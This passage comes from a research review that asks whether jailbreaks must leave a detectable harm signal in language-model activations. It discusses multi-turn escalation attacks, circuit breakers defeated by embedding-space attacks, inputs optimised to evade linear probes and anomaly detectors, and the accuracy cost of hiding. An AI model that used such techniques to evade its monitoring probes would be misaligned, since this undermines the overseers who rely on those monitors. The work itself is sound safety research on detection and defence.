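The moderation test shows how much the score depends on which examples make up the harmful average. When Zhao and colleagues added about 50 examples of a category to that average, detection of sexual content on Qwen2 rose from 21.5% to 94.1%. Most of these texts went from being scored as harmless to being scored as harmful, although the model and its activations had not changed, so the shift can't reflect a change in what the model believed. The low scores for persuasion prompts are similarly ambiguous. These prompts are long, polite paragraphs, while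 the harmful average came from short, blunt requests, so a negative score could mean that the model judged the request harmless or only that the prompt's style moved it closer to the harmless group.

Measuring harmfulness at the last word of a request is also awkward, because the activation there carries information about that particular token. If the harmful examples tend to end differently from the harmless ones, perhaps without a full stop, the harmfulness direction will partly track the ending. Steering results are less vulnerable to this problem, since a direction for full stops seems unlikely to change an answer about harm. But a direction can contain both a harm component and a punctuation component, in which case the harm component would make steering work while the punctuation component distorted the readings of individual jailbreaks.

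Results from a few models may also fail to generalise. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) gave the same safety training to models from 75 pretraining runs, each with one billion parameters, and recorded which jailbreak prompts got past each model. The results for two copies of one run that differed only in the order of their safety training examples had a correlation of 0.984. For two runs on the same data with different random seeds, the correlation was 0.811, and the same attack template was the most effective on both models in only 27% of pairs. Whether a template leaves the harm reading intact may vary in the same way, which would make the exception for templates on Qwen2 unsurprising.

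Nearly all of these experiments used models with 1 to 20 billion parameters, much smaller than the commercial systems that detectors protect. Chua and colleagues report that the harmfulness and refusal directions carry over to versions of Llama and Qwen with about 70 billion parameters, but the reply-inversion results, which provide the main causal evidence, come from models with 14 billion or fewer.

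## Jailbreaks that escalate over several turns

Persuasion prompts, which Zhao and colleagues' detector often missed, put the whole request into one message. In a multi-turn jailbreak, the user spreads the request over a conversation in plain language, and no single message needs to look harmful. Someone who defends the necessity claim only for jailbreaks that people can write by hand still has to account for these conversations.

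People write multi-turn jailbreaks by hand. In *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, Li, Han and colleagues (2024) gave experienced human testers up to 30 minutes per attempt and a chat window that showed neither activations nor output probabilities. The testers attacked four versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, each with a different defence, on 240 harmful requests. On the three open versions, one of which used circuit breaking, their success rate was 19.6 to 65.4 percentage points above that of six automated attacks combined. On the closed version, they succeeded 70.4% of the time, while Zou and colleagues, who created it, had reported 0% for automated attacks such as GCG and PAIR. About 92% of the testers' successes took more than one turn. Li and colleagues advise caution in comparing the human and automated rates, because the set-ups differed and the human attackers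 had more freedom.

Zou and colleagues had limited their method to single-turn conversations, so these results don't contradict their claims. But their reason for expecting the method to work also applies to longer conversations. If a model can produce dangerous instructions only when it is in a certain internal state, that state should be as necessary in the fifth turn as in the first.

### The same reply after a longer conversation

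Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues (2025), in *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks*, tested this by running the escalation method Crescendo on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and its circuit-breaker version. With ten harmful objectives and 20 automated attempts at each, Crescendo succeeded 64.2% of the time on the original model and 54.2% on the circuit-breaker version. Zou and colleagues had reported an average success rate of 3.8% on the circuit-breaker version for single-turn attacks that it had not seen in training.

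The 54.2% figure is rough. Success on individual objectives ranged from 7.1% to 94.4%, and 20 completed attempts cannot produce a rate of 7.1%, so some attempts must have been left out of the count. A language model judged which attempts succeeded, and its verdicts did not always match the researchers' own definition of success. The researchers therefore carried out five attacks by hand for the detailed analysis.

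They then trained a probe for each model, a small neural network that labels individual tokens of a reply as harmful or harmless. The harmful tokens came from 2,400 replies in Zou and colleagues' circuit-breaking data and the harmless ones from 2,400 ordinary replies. Accuracy on held-out tokens was 0.997 for the original model and 0.999 for the hardened one. However, they describe splitting the tokens at random, which would put tokens from the same reply in both the training and test data and make near-perfect accuracy easier to reach.

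The main experiment kept the harmful reply fixed and varied what came before it. The researchers fed the final reply of each conversation back to the model after only the last user message, then after the last two exchanges, and so on up to the whole conversation. Because of attention, identical words can produce different activations after different text. As the researchers included more of the conversation, the probes generally labelled a smaller share of the reply's tokens as harmful. The sharpest drop usually came when they added the second-to-last exchange, though one of the five conversations did not show it. With the whole conversation included, the reply's activations were closer to those of harmless text than of harmful text. When the researchers replaced the conversation with the blunt harmful request, the share of tokens labelled harmful rose again in every case.

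Pasting the earlier turns into a single message left the probes' labels almost unchanged, so the content of those turns matters much more than the markers between them. Preventing the final reply from drawing on the model's own earlier replies raised the harmful share in some conversations and barely changed it in others, so the user's messages alone can apparently produce much of the effect.

Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest that no message contains an explicitly harmful context, so the model stays in a "benign" region of its activation space from turn to turn and still represents the last reply as harmless. If so, the judgement version of the necessity claim is false for these conversations. But the probes were trained only to distinguish one collection of replies from another, and the researchers say it is hard to know how much of the result reflects harmfulness rather than some other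 difference. The training text was also all single exchanges. A useful control would have been to test the same harmful reply after several turns of unrelated small talk. If the share classified as harmful fell there too, the cause would be the probes' unfamiliarity with long conversations.

A detector could still catch a reply with a smaller share of flagged tokens. Suppose the probes flag 15% of the tokens in a harmful 300-token reply and 0.3% in harmless replies of the same length. That is 45 tokens against about one, so a simple count would separate them. Bailey and colleagues' linear probe, which used much the same harmful training data on the same original model, caught 90% of successful multi-turn jailbreaks from the reply at a 1% false-positive rate. Whether counting would work here depends on how many tokens the probes flag in long harmless conversations, which Bullwinkel and colleagues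 did not measure.

Their result is still a warning for the common-detector version. The signal that a single-turn probe uses became weaker, even though the harmful text stayed the same and nobody had designed the conversations to evade a probe. It is uncertain how far this generalises, because the result comes from five conversations, one attack method and one model family.

### Directions fitted to whole conversations

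In a larger study, *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks* (September 2026), Husieva and Alvarez reach what looks like the opposite conclusion, arguing that these attacks do not work by suppressing the model's representation of harm. They tested Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B against three automated frameworks: Crescendo; ActorAttack, which approaches a subject indirectly through fictional characters connected with it; and X-Teaming, which plans a strategy before starting the conversation.

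Each framework attacked 100 harmful goals, with 20 attempts per goal and at most ten turns per attempt. Husieva and Alvarez compared these attacks with ordinary dialogues about 100 harmless goals on matching topics. They read the activation at the last token of the attacker's message, where Zhao and colleagues had found that activations cluster by harm. They computed one harmfulness direction from the final turns of the attacks and the harmless dialogues, a second from the same goals posed as single requests, and a third from those goals preceded by harmless filler turns. They tested on 50 harmful and 50 harmless goals from a different collection.

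Harmful and harmless conversations were easier to tell apart in the middle and late turns than in the early ones, especially with the direction fitted to conversations. The separation was best in the middle to late layers with the whole conversation as input, and it got worse when the researchers removed the history or merged all the turns into one message. The harm signal at the attacker's last message therefore depends on the earlier turns, which strengthened it here.

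Husieva and Alvarez also computed a direction from the difference between successful and failed attacks, as a stand-in for refusal. It had little in common with the harmfulness direction, a result that extends Zhao and colleagues' separation of harm and refusal to longer conversations. On this account, the model's activations represent that the conversation is heading towards harm, but the model still complies.

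### Why the two studies disagree

Bullwinkel and colleagues read activations on the words of the model's reply, while Husieva and Alvarez read them at the end of the user's message, before the reply began. Activations at the end of a message could reflect that the conversation has turned towards something harmful, even if the individual words of the reply then look much like a history lesson or a chemistry textbook. Merging the turns barely changed the readings on the reply, but it reduced the separation at the user's message.

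The training data also differed. Bullwinkel and colleagues asked whether harmful replies in a long conversation resemble harmful replies in a single exchange, while Husieva and Alvarez looked for any difference between attack conversations and harmless ones. To see how both can succeed, suppose an activation has two numbers, one that is high for harmful single requests and one that rises as an attack conversation unfolds. Harmless text stays near (0, 0). A harmful conversation starts at (0.9, 0.1), moves to (0.5, 0.6) and ends at (0.2, 1). A probe trained on single requests measures the first number, which falls from 0.9 to 0.2, while a direction fitted to conversations measures the second, which rises from 0.1 to 1. Both measurements are correct in this toy example, but neither number alone shows whether the model classifies the conversation as harmful.

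The studies roughly agree where their methods are most similar. Husieva and Alvarez found that the direction computed from single requests was less consistent across layers than the one fitted to conversations, and concluded that single-turn directions often don't align with those in long conversations. Both studies suggest that a detector trained only on single turns is a poor choice for multi-turn jailbreaks.

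The studies differ over the judgement version. Husieva and Alvarez's result supports it in that something linked to harm remained readable at the user's last message in attacks that often succeeded. But their analysis is correlational, as they acknowledge. They did not steer the model along the direction or run a test like reply inversion, so the direction could reflect the content of the conversation without reflecting a judgement of it. Neither study affects the information version.

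### What else could separate the conversations

The direction could separate the test goals well just by detecting their topic. Nearly all of the 50 harmless goals are everyday questions or trivia, such as the entry fees for a national park or how to cook a turkey, while the harmful ones concern crime, abuse and discrimination. A direction that responds to talk of crime would separate them well, and better in late turns than in early ones, since the attack conversations begin innocently and only later reach their subject. Husieva and Alvarez offer a similar explanation, that later messages express harmful intent more explicitly. They matched their training goals by topic, which reduces this problem when fitting the direction, but matched goals can lead to quite different conversations after several turns.

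A direction fitted at the final turn should work best near that turn, which may explain part of the rise over the course of a conversation.

*GRAF* (2025), a paper on another multi-turn attack, used more closely matched comparisons. Each harmless query had the same verb and sentence structure as its harmful counterpart, and a similar length. As the dialogue history grew, the activations of the harmful queries moved closer to those of the harmless ones. These activations were also read from the input, so the difference between reading the input and reading the reply cannot fully explain the conflicting results. The shift was small and the paper's purpose was to build an attack, but the result is a reason to doubt that harm generally becomes easier to detect in activations as conversations get longer.

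Differences in conversation length can also inflate a classifier's score. In *PsychoPass*, Ozmen and Majumdar (2026) used the path each conversation took through a space of text representations to predict which of 7,525 Crescendo attacks would succeed, and reached an AUC of 0.991. Nearly all of that came from length, because successful attacks ended after 3.3 turns on average and failed ones ran to the limit of eight. Removing the number of turns from the classifier's input made no difference, since the total length of the path carried the same information. When they compared only the first six turns of conversations that had at least six, the AUC fell to between 0.65 and 0.70.

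Their classifiers did not read the target model's activations, and they compared successful attacks with failed ones, so the size of the drop does not carry over to harmfulness probes. The problem could still arise wherever attack conversations and harmless dialogues differ in length. Husieva and Alvarez's control with filler turns tests whether a request's position in a conversation matters, but it does not by itself make the attacks and the harmless dialogues equally long.

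The choice of harmless conversations can make an even larger difference. *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* tested a detector that reads gradients, which describe how the model's weights would have to change to make a compliant answer more likely. The attacks were the 537 successful conversations that Li and colleagues had collected from their human testers. The detector's AUC was 0.98 against 183 harmless conversations written by a language model, scoring three user messages at a time, but 0.76 against 2,000 real chats of similar length to the attacks. A threshold chosen on the synthetic chats wrongly flagged 8.7% of them and 90.9% of the real ones.

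The same detector did better on the human-written attacks than on automated ones. When it scored each user message separately and kept the highest score, its AUC was 0.81 for the human conversations and 0.50 for 149 successful Crescendo attacks on the same model. When it scored three messages at a time, the Crescendo AUC fell to 0.31, so the attacks usually scored lower than ordinary chats, although the attacking program had not tried to lower the score. One likely reason for the low scores is that the detector saw only the user's messages, while the harmful material in these attacks mostly appears in the model's reply. On a different model, Qwen2.5-7B, the AUC for the human-written attacks was between 0.55 and 0.59, however many messages the detector scored at a time.

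This detector measures gradients, so its failures are not direct evidence about probes on activations. They do show that a jailbreak written in plain language, with no attempt to evade detection, can still lack a visible signal.

### Different frameworks, different directions

Husieva and Alvarez also tested whether a direction learned from one attack framework works on another. Each direction usually did best on its own framework. Crescendo and ActorAttack had the most similar directions. X-Teaming's were nearly at right angles to the others, and transfer to and from it was weaker. Overall, transfer was moderate, although the directions had fairly low cosine similarity.

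A simple model explains how directions that point mostly different ways can still transfer a little. Suppose that harmless conversations are scattered around a centre with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction, and that each attack framework shifts activations by 3 standard deviations along a direction of its own. If two frameworks' directions have cosine $c$, then a detector for one of them sees the other's attacks shifted by only $3c$, and

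$$\mathrm{AUC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{3c}{\sqrt{2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard bell-curve variable is below $z$. The $\sqrt{2}$ comes from comparing two random scores, one from each group. Recall at 1% false positives follows from the same assumptions, with the threshold at 2.33 standard deviations.

| Cosine between the two directions | AUC on the other framework | Recall at 1% false positives |
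|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (same direction) | 0.98 | 75% |
| 0.4 | 0.80 | 13% |
| 0.1 | 0.58 | 2% |

At a cosine of 0.4, the AUC still looks respectable, but the detector misses 87% of the other framework's attacks at a deployable threshold. Moderate transfer in AUC is therefore weak support for the common-detector version of the claim. These numbers depend on the toy assumptions, whereas real activations scatter unevenly and the size of the shift varies.

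Husieva and Alvarez interpret the pattern as several directions within a broader harmfulness subspace, a set of related directions that together carry information about harm. This would be an intermediate case between a single harmful region and a vast number of them. Three frameworks are too few to tell whether the number of directions is small. A detector covering all three would have to divide its allowance of false alarms among several directions.

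### Probes trained on conversations

If the problem came only from training on single turns, adding conversations to the training data should fix it. The Gemini probes of Kramár and colleagues test this, because their training data included synthetic conversations that escalate towards cyberattacks, along with security conversations that resemble the attacks but never turn malicious. These similar conversations provide a comparison that everyday trivia doesn't. The table gives error rates for three probes and for Gemini 2.5 Flash, which reads the text.

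| Classifier | Short attacks missed | Multi-turn attacks missed | Harmless security conversations flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over tokens | 13.7% | 63.3% | 8.2% |
| Linear probe, highest moving average | 11.4% | 5.4% | 75.4% |
| Probe selected for further tests | 8.6% | 26.3% | 11.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.6% | 13.5% | 19.7% |

The averaging probe, a design that works badly on long inputs, missed nearly two thirds of the multi-turn attacks. Taking the highest moving average caught almost all of them but also flagged three quarters of the harmless security conversations. The selected probe, which has a more elaborate design, still missed about three times as many multi-turn attacks as short ones. Flash missed fewer multi-turn attacks than the selected probe but raised more false alarms, and it also did worse on conversations than on short requests. The false-alarm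 rates are consistent with a test set of only 61 harmless conversations, so small differences in the last column mean little.

The short and multi-turn attacks concerned the same subject, and the probe used the same threshold for both, so the general difficulty of classifying cyberattack requests cannot explain the gap between them. However, the probes read only the input. Bailey and colleagues' linear probe caught more multi-turn jailbreaks from the reply than from the prompt, so a probe on Gemini's replies might catch some of the attacks that were missed. Someone who believes harm must show in a model's activations can still argue that it appears once the model writes the harmful reply, but not that training on conversations was enough to make it visible before the model replies.

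## Jailbreaks found by optimisation

Like hand-written jailbreaks, an automated search that optimises only for harmful output tests whether harm usually shows in a model's activations when nobody tries to hide it, while a search that also optimises to evade the detector tests whether harm can be hidden at all.

Even if a detector misses few jailbreaks, someone who selects among many can reliably find one it misses. Suppose the detector's scores for harmless texts follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so a threshold of 2.33 flags 1% of them. Suppose also that scores for successful jailbreaks follow a bell curve with mean 4 and the same standard deviation, so the detector catches about 95% of them. If someone has 100 independent jailbreaks and keeps the one with the lowest score, it has a 99% chance of falling below the threshold. This couldn't happen on the one-region picture,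 however long the search.

Optimised jailbreaks that aren't designed to evade detectors add little to the evidence from hand-written ones, because Bailey and colleagues' linear probe on replies caught GCG suffixes about as often as it caught other ordinary jailbreaks.

### Circuit breakers and what later tests found

Circuit breaking has no separate detector, but it relies on the same claim. Zou and colleagues retrained a model with two penalties. Let $r$ be the original model's activation for some text and $r'$ the retrained model's activation for the same text. The penalties are

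$$\max(0, \cos(r, r')) \ \text{ for harmful text}, \qquad \lVert r - r' \rVert \ \text{ for harmless text}.$$

The penalty for harmful text reaches zero when the new activation is at right angles to the old one, and so no longer resembles the state that produced the harmful answer. The penalty for harmless text keeps the activations on that text as they were. To satisfy both, the model has to treat harmful and harmless text differently, so it in effect learns its own harmfulness detector.

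In results from June 2024, average attack success on Llama-3-8B-Instruct over ten tests fell from 38.1% to 3.8%, and success under an embedding-space attack fell from 80.4% to 9.6%. The model's score on a conversation test barely changed, from 8.05 to 8.00.

A month later, *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* (Schwinn and Geisler, 2024) reported 100% success for embedding-space attacks on both circuit-breaker models. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) also reports 100% on HarmBench, the benchmark Zou and colleagues had used. Schwinn and Geisler counted an attack as successful if any one of several replies was harmful, which is more generous than the original count. When they judged one reply per request, success on the Llama model was 51.7%, still more than five times the original figure.

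An embedding-space attack that can change the vectors without limit seems to defeat every defence. Schwinn and Geisler also reached a 100% success rate on three ordinary models, as they had expected from earlier work in other areas of machine learning. *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026), which proposes its own defence, reports that such attacks "essentially always succeed against all methods" unless the tester restricts them. Unrestricted attacks are therefore of little use for comparing defences.

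Low success rates are not much more informative. *Improving Large Language Model Safety with Contrastive Representation Learning* (2025) compared defences under six settings of an embedding-space attack. Under one setting, the attack succeeded 2% of the time on circuit breakers and 20% on a rival defence, RepBend. Under another, it succeeded 12% on circuit breakers and 2% on RepBend. The ranking of the two defences depended on the setting, so the 9.6% success rate from June 2024 is best read as a minimum for what an attacker could achieve.

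Circuit breakers could have failed for two reasons. The harmful answers might have come from internal states that the training never covered, which would count against the idea that every attack leads to the same state. Or the attacks might have led to the usual states and the retraining was too weak to disrupt them, which would be a problem with the method rather than the idea.

Bailey and colleagues found some evidence for the first explanation. They trained new probes on the circuit-breaker model and tested them on inputs optimised only for harmful output. Several of the probes that read the prompt had recall at or near zero. Probes that read the reply still worked at a 1% false-positive rate, though their scores had moved much closer to those of harmless text. Bailey and colleagues interpret this to mean that an input has to look harmless to the model's built-in detector to get past it,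 and then looks harmless to outside probes as well. On such a model, the distinction between detector-aware inputs and other optimised ones starts to become less clear, because an input has to avoid detection to get an answer.

### Hiding from a probe

On the standard Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the probes did well on ordinary jailbreaks but worse on detector-aware inputs. In embedding-space attacks, recall often fell from 100% to 0%, while about 90% of attempts still produced harmful output. Inputs made of real text lowered recall for every probe, but they did not fully evade the probes applied to the reply, and fewer of them worked as jailbreaks.

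The text results are also less precise, because Bailey and colleagues used only 20 harmful requests. If a probe caught 6 of the 20, its true recall could be between about 15% and 52%. The team expects better search methods to narrow the gap between text and embedding-space inputs.

One reason for the gap is that some kinds of input allow more freedom than others, which *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* measures in bits. One freely chosen vector has 65,536 bits, about as many as 3,900 tokens of text. By that count a long prompt would also have plenty of room, so the limit on text may come from the difficulty of searching it. The bit count is not enough to tell whether hidden text jailbreaks do not exist or have not been found.

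Inputs that evaded one probe often evaded probes of another kind too, so keeping several similar probes would not necessarily help. Bailey and colleagues also tried anomaly detectors, which learn what activations for harmless text usually look like and flag anything unusual. These should be harder to evade because they don't rely on assumptions about what harm looks like, but they also missed harmful output whose activations lay within the usual range for harmless text.

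*Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot* argues that any defence that intervenes only when an activation at one layer is too far from the harmless ones can't respond to an activation that lies among them. The author has since reported that errors in the evaluation code leave the paper's experiments unsupported, but the argument doesn't depend on the experiments. It is close to a tautology, since it leaves open whether activations in that region can produce harmful output. Bailey and colleagues provide evidence that they can, but so far it is mainly embedding-space evidence.

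### A probe at the layer that controls compliance

One could object that these probes measure the wrong thing, and that a probe placed where the model makes its decision would be harder to evade. In *Where Do LLMs Decide to Break the Rules?* (September 2026), Wen, Liu and colleagues tested a similar idea on prompt injection. The system prompt told a model to act as a customer-service assistant and stick to the company's products, and the user's message told it to abandon that role.

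To find which layers affected whether the model obeyed an attack, the researchers ran the open model Qwen3-4B on attacks that it obeyed. One layer at a time, they replaced the activation at the prompt's last token with the average from runs in which the model had resisted. Up to layer 18 of 36, this made little difference. At layer 24, it stopped the model from obeying in about 90% of cases, while random changes of the same size had much less effect. Yet a probe could tell attacks from ordinary messages with at least 80% accuracy at every layer, including the first, so the activations carried this information many layers before replacing them had much effect on the model's behaviour.

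Wen and colleagues compared three probes on a harder test, in which the harmless messages used the vocabulary of attacks. A linear probe at layer 24 did best, with an AUC of 0.993. It also caught every attack in five kinds of disguised text, such as words with digits in place of letters, while a probe at layer 1 caught only 13.3%. These disguises were not designed with the probe in mind. On inputs that were, the layer-24 probe's recall at 5% false positives fell from 1.00 to 0.475, and the model still complied. The recall of a separate classifier that reads only the text fell from 0.625 to 0.600.

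These recall figures are all multiples of 1/40, which suggests a test on 40 attacks. If so, the text classifier caught one fewer attack than before, and the probe's recall could plausibly be anywhere from about 33% to 63%. The search did not target the text classifier, so the result doesn't show that text classifiers are harder to evade, but it does show that the two detectors fail on different inputs. If their misses were independent, flagging any input that either one flags would catch $1 - 0.525 \times 0.4 = 79\%$ of these attacks, with a false alarm rate of up to 10%. An attacker who knew about both detectors could search for inputs that evade both.

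Wen and colleagues interpret layer 24 as where the activations reflect the model's decision to comply. The evasion result makes it doubtful that the probe measures that decision, because its score fell on half the attacks while the model went on complying. They had trained the probe to separate attacks from harmless messages, and the model resisted many of the attacks in their data. A layer can strongly influence behaviour even if the direction that a probe reads there has little influence.

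Prompt injection is also only an analogy for harm. Telling a shop assistant to write a poem counts as an attack in this setting, but the request isn't dangerous, and the experiment doesn't depend on the model judging anything to be harmful.

### Retraining on what the detector missed

A defender can train a new detector on the inputs that evaded the old one. Bailey and colleagues repeated this for more than 70 rounds, searching for new attacks on the latest detector each time. Each retrained detector caught every earlier attack, but the next search always found one it missed. The share of attempts that produced harmful output stayed high when the detector was a small neural network. It was more erratic, at around 50%, when the detector was a set of linear probes.

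This is the best available evidence on how many regions of activation space lead to harmful output. It counts against the intermediate case described earlier, in which there are only about five. Bailey and colleagues ran 70 rounds and suggest that there are more than 70 harmfulness directions. But if each round had completely closed off one direction, the defender would have dealt with less than 2% of the 4,096 dimensions of an activation, so the experiment can't distinguish between a few hundred regions and an unlimited supply. They acknowledge that a much longer run might have left the attacker with nothing to find.

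A defender could monitor a few hundred directions if they were known, but has no way to find them before an attacker does. Suppose harmless scores follow a bell curve along every direction, and one linear probe monitors each direction. To keep false alarms at 1% in total, each of 70 probes may flag one harmless text in 7,000, which raises the threshold from 2.33 standard deviations for a single probe to 3.63. With 4,096 probes, the threshold rises only to 4.57. Harmful activations beyond that threshold along any one of the directions would still trigger a probe.

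Perfect recall on earlier attacks may also mean less than it seems to. Each round supplied many harmful activations, but they all came from one attack and probably resembled one another, which would make the effective number of training examples nearer 70 than the thousands a probe normally gets. A flexible detector could learn to recognise each attack by some peculiarity without learning what the attacks had in common. The experiment also tested only probes that read the prompt, and only embedding-space inputs, so its results may not apply to probes that read the reply, which were harder to evade throughout.

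Bailey and colleagues also tried keeping the probe fixed and retraining the language model so that its activations would remain readable under attack. Before retraining, an attack took about ten minutes on one graphics processor and succeeded 95% of the time. Afterwards, it took about ten hours to reach 35%. The probe detected none of the successful attacks in either case. They think a better-tuned attack could exceed 35%. Making an attack take 60 times as long is a real gain for a defender, but it doesn't support the claim that harm must show in a model's activations.

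Keeping the detector secret is another option. *Adaptively Robust LLM Monitoring via Activation Watermarking* (2026) points out that if a monitor is public and gives the same score every time, an attacker can run an exact copy, so whatever evades the copy evades the original. It proposes a monitor that depends on a secret key. The attacker can then practise only against a substitute with a different key. In the notation used earlier, a defender who picks the key $k$ at random needs

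$$\forall x:\quad H(x) \Rightarrow \Pr_k\big[D_k(a(x)) = 1\big] \geq 0.9,$$

or some other high probability. This is weaker than the common-detector version, since every single $D_k$ may miss something, provided that no input evades more than a tenth of them. It is stronger than the claim that some detector or other catches each input. Whether it holds depends on how different the detectors are, and the ease with which evasion carried over between Bailey and colleagues' probes is a bad sign for a defender who just trains the same kind of probe several times and keeps one secret.

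Combining different kinds of detector looks more promising. *Beyond Black-Box Obfuscation* (2025) tested detectors on models with backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a trigger in the input sets off. On two collections of text, it found no case in which all its detection methods failed at once. But the attacker in that study had altered the model's weights rather than the inputs, and Bailey and colleagues, who also studied backdoors, found that an attacker who controlled training could evade several kinds of detector together.

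### What the evasions imply for each version of the claim

Bailey and colleagues attacked several types of detector, including linear probes, small neural networks and anomaly detectors, and the results count against the common-detector version for every type. No finite set of failures can rule out all detectors, but someone who still believes in a universal one has to say what sort of detector it would be and why it would not share these weaknesses. The best candidate so far is reading the reply over many layers, which made evasion harder but did not prevent it.

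A probe's failure doesn't count against the information version, and the retraining experiment gives it some direct support. After each round, a new detector could separate the inputs that had evaded the old one from harmless text, so the activations differed in ways that a fairly simple detector could learn from examples. But the new detectors may have picked up signs of the attack rather than of harm. Testing them on harmless requests altered in the same way as the harmful ones would help to tell which.

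Activations have a clear advantage in detecting attacks on text classifiers. In *Trojan-Speak*, Sel, He and colleagues (2026) found that probes on activations could detect harmful content in encoded text with a high AUC when the model understood the encoding. They left false alarms and resistance to detector-aware inputs for later work. The account of usable information predicts that probes can detect such content, since the model has to decode a request before it can answer it. Nobody had selected the encoded text to lower the probe's score, so the result is evidence about disguised text, not about attempts to hide harm from the probe.

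The implications for the judgement version depend on what the probes measured. If a probe's score tracked the model's own judgement that a request was harmful, an input that brought the score to the level of harmless text would have changed or bypassed that judgement. If the score tracked the style of the training data, the model might still have judged the request harmful. To evade the earlier toy probe, which relied mostly on style, a detector-aware search would only have to change the style.

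The probes that read the prompt may have learned partly to recognise a coming refusal rather than harm. They read the prompt's last token, where Zhao and colleagues found that activations cluster mainly by whether the model is about to refuse. The harmful requests they were trained on were plain ones, most of which the model would have refused. Any successful jailbreak prevents refusal, so a low score may in part reflect only that. This can't be the whole explanation, because the same kind of probe detected most ordinary jailbreaks, which had also prevented refusal. Still, evading a probe on the reply is better evidence about harm than evading a probe on the prompt.

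A direct test would apply Zhao and colleagues' reply-inversion task to inputs that evade a probe. If the model still answered that the request could cause harm, the probe would have failed to detect a judgement the model still made. If it answered that the request was harmless, the judgement version would be false for those inputs. The answer might be hard to interpret, since an input that makes a model comply could also make it agree with whatever the question seems to suggest. Bailey and colleagues did not run this kind of test, so their results neither confirm nor refute the judgement version.

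### The cost of hiding

The strongest evidence for some version of the necessity claim comes from another experiment by Bailey and colleagues, in which hiding from detectors made the model worse at its task. They studied SQL, a language for querying databases, instead of harmful text because SQL is easy to define and its quality can be checked. They used detectors to identify when the open model Gemma-2-2B was writing SQL, and measured the quality of its queries by running them on a test database and comparing the results with the correct ones.

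Detector-aware inputs reduced recall to nearly zero, and nearly all of the outputs still contained SQL. But the queries were wrong more often, and the share of correct queries fell as the inputs had to hide the activity in more of the model's 26 layers. For each of the four types of detector, the 95% interval for the correlation between the number of layers and the share of correct queries was entirely below zero.

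The earlier toy model of tied detectors suggests that this is because each additional layer adds a constraint, whereas hiding from one layer may leave enough directions that lower the score without changing the output. The loss was slightly larger for probes that used a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites an activation as a combination of a few features out of many thousands. Bailey and colleagues suggest that these probes cover more of the features the model needs for the task, but they are wary of generalising from one case.

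They ran into a different kind of limit when they tried to turn a model's activations towards right angles with their usual values while keeping its output the same. By the time the cosine between the altered and usual activations had fallen to about 0.3, the level for two unrelated chats, the output was mostly incoherent. So there is a limit to how far activations can be changed, but it gives a linear probe very little protection. In the even cloud described earlier, an activation is typically 64 standard deviations from the centre. Moving it 6 standard deviations at right angles, along the probe's direction, is enough to take a harmful text to the middle of the harmless scores, and the cosine between the old and new activations is still 0.996.

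The SQL result matters for harmful output because the automatic grader in the harmfulness experiments couldn't test whether instructions worked, as a database can test a query by running it. The grader could only tell from the text that a reply contained detailed instructions. Some of the 90% of hidden attempts that counted as successes might have contained mistakes that would make the instructions useless. Defenders could then make the narrower claim that harmful output must show in the activations if it is also correct. The SQL experiment doesn't establish even this, since some of the hidden queries were still correct.

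The narrower claim would be more valuable if hiding reduced a model's performance more on harder tasks, because the outputs that developers fear most are long and technical. It might do so. Suppose that a model gets each step of a task right with probability 0.99 normally and 0.97 when it has to hide its activations, and that one wrong step spoils the result. A five-step task then succeeds 95% of the time without hiding and 86% with it, while a fifty-step task succeeds 61% and 22% of the time. But the gap per step could shrink in a more capable model, and a model that checks its work can recover from a mistake.

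The closest evidence concerns the jailbreak tax, the loss of accuracy in answers obtained through a jailbreak. *The Jailbreak Tax* (2025) measured it on maths problems that the researchers had instructed a 70-billion-parameter Llama model to refuse. The tax did not appear to increase across four levels of difficulty, from school word problems to the hardest level of a competition set. That counts against the simple calculation, though the jailbreaks only had to get past a refusal, not hide anything from a probe.

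A larger study, *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (May 2026), tested 28 jailbreaks on five Claude models, using harmless biology questions as a stand-in for dangerous ones. The loss of capability shrank as the models became more capable, and for the strongest model, Opus 4.6 at its highest thinking effort, it was minimal under nearly every jailbreak. The loss tended to persist on tasks that needed a lot of reasoning, and was substantial in a preliminary test where the model worked as an agent. Difficulty did seem to matter here, but a better model made up for much of it. The study concludes that developers should not rely on the loss when they argue that a model is safe, partly because the strongest attackers can already get past deployed safeguards without losing much capability.

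The same may be true of hiding. Bailey and colleagues used a model with 2 billion parameters, which already struggled with some of the queries. A larger model might have enough spare capacity to write correct SQL by a less usual internal route. They varied the number of layers to hide from but used the same problems throughout, so they did not measure how the loss of accuracy from hiding changes with difficulty. Measuring that would require hiding from the same layers on easy and hard problems, in models of several sizes.

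## Whether limiting the claim to natural jailbreaks is principled

Detector-aware inputs have evaded every type of probe that Bailey and colleagues attacked, so defenders of the necessity claim have a motive for limiting it to natural jailbreaks. The limit is principled only if we can tell which jailbreaks are natural before running a detector on them. If a defender calls a jailbreak unnatural because a probe missed it, the claim becomes true by definition, and would be equally true of a detector that flagged inputs at random.

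A natural jailbreak could be one that a person wrote, one that exists as text, one that reads fluently, or one that nobody selected using feedback from a detector. None of these definitions depends on whether the detector caught the input.

### Written by a person

A model computes its activations from the text it receives, so a probe gives a string the same score whether a person or a program wrote it. Authorship can therefore matter only if people and programs tend to write different kinds of text.

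It is also hard to say who wrote a jailbreak when people use software to help. Cunningham and colleagues report that experts found universal jailbreaks, which are single strategies that work on most harmful questions in a subject, for one of Anthropic's earlier classifier systems. The experts needed substantial effort and automated tools, so defining natural jailbreaks by who wrote them doesn't settle whether theirs were natural.

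### Reachable as text

Someone who uses a model through a chat window or a text API cannot choose the vectors that enter the first layer. A defender of the claim could therefore exclude any attack that no text can reproduce. This would rule out embedding-space attacks, which produced the lowest recall in Bailey and colleagues' experiments.

Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026), in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, prove the related result that, with probability one, no prompt produces the steered activations. A model accepts only finitely many prompts, so the activations that text can produce are isolated points in a continuous space, and a steered activation would have to land exactly on one of them.

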